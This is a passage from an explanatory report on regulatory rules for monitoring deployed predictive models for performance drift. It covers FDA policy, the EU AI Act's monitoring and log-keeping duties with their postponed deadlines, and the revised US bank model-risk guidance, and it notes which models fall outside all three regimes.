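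Such a plan could cover recalibration on each hospital's own data, but it could hardly have covered a new input for COVID-19, which nobody foresaw. It makes updates easier but does not require every company to look for reasons to update.

FDA policy on monitoring is less settled. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how companies and hospitals detect drift and what triggers a closer look. It noted that tests on past data are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. The agency stressed that the request was not guidance, but a separate draft guidance from January 2025 does address monitoring after launch. In April 2026 the agency still planned to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal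 year.

### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act creates binding duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 72* requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. *Article 26* requires the deployer, such as a hospital that uses the system, to monitor it and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

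Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is barely enough for a model that predicts death within 180 days, because a hospital that deleted its logs after six months would lose the earliest predictions just as their outcomes became known.

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and access to essential services. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, including medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the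 first duties apply.

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but most others already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. In most of the documented failures, however, the model stayed the same while the world changed. A company could launch a sepsis model in 2027, leave its design alone and keep selling it to private hospitals without these duties. If retraining counts as a significant change, the company would also have a reason not to retrain the model.

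### Guidance for US banks, and models outside the rules

US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, describes sound practice as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. If it doesn't, the bank may need an overlay, recalibration or a new model. Banks should also monitor models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the formula secret. At the same time, the agencies withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

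The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if managing models poorly leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a bank's fraud filter built on a language model like the one tested on Coinbase payments. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical basis, so it no longer applies once a bank falls back on such a rule.

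Many of the models in the documented failures would fall outside all three sets of rules. Google Flu Trends was neither a medical device under FDA review nor a bank model, and it made no decisions about individuals. The rules also appear not to cover shops' demand forecasts, Instacart's availability estimates, Zillow's bids, ordinary spam filters, or a model that a US hospital builds for its own patients and never submits to the FDA.
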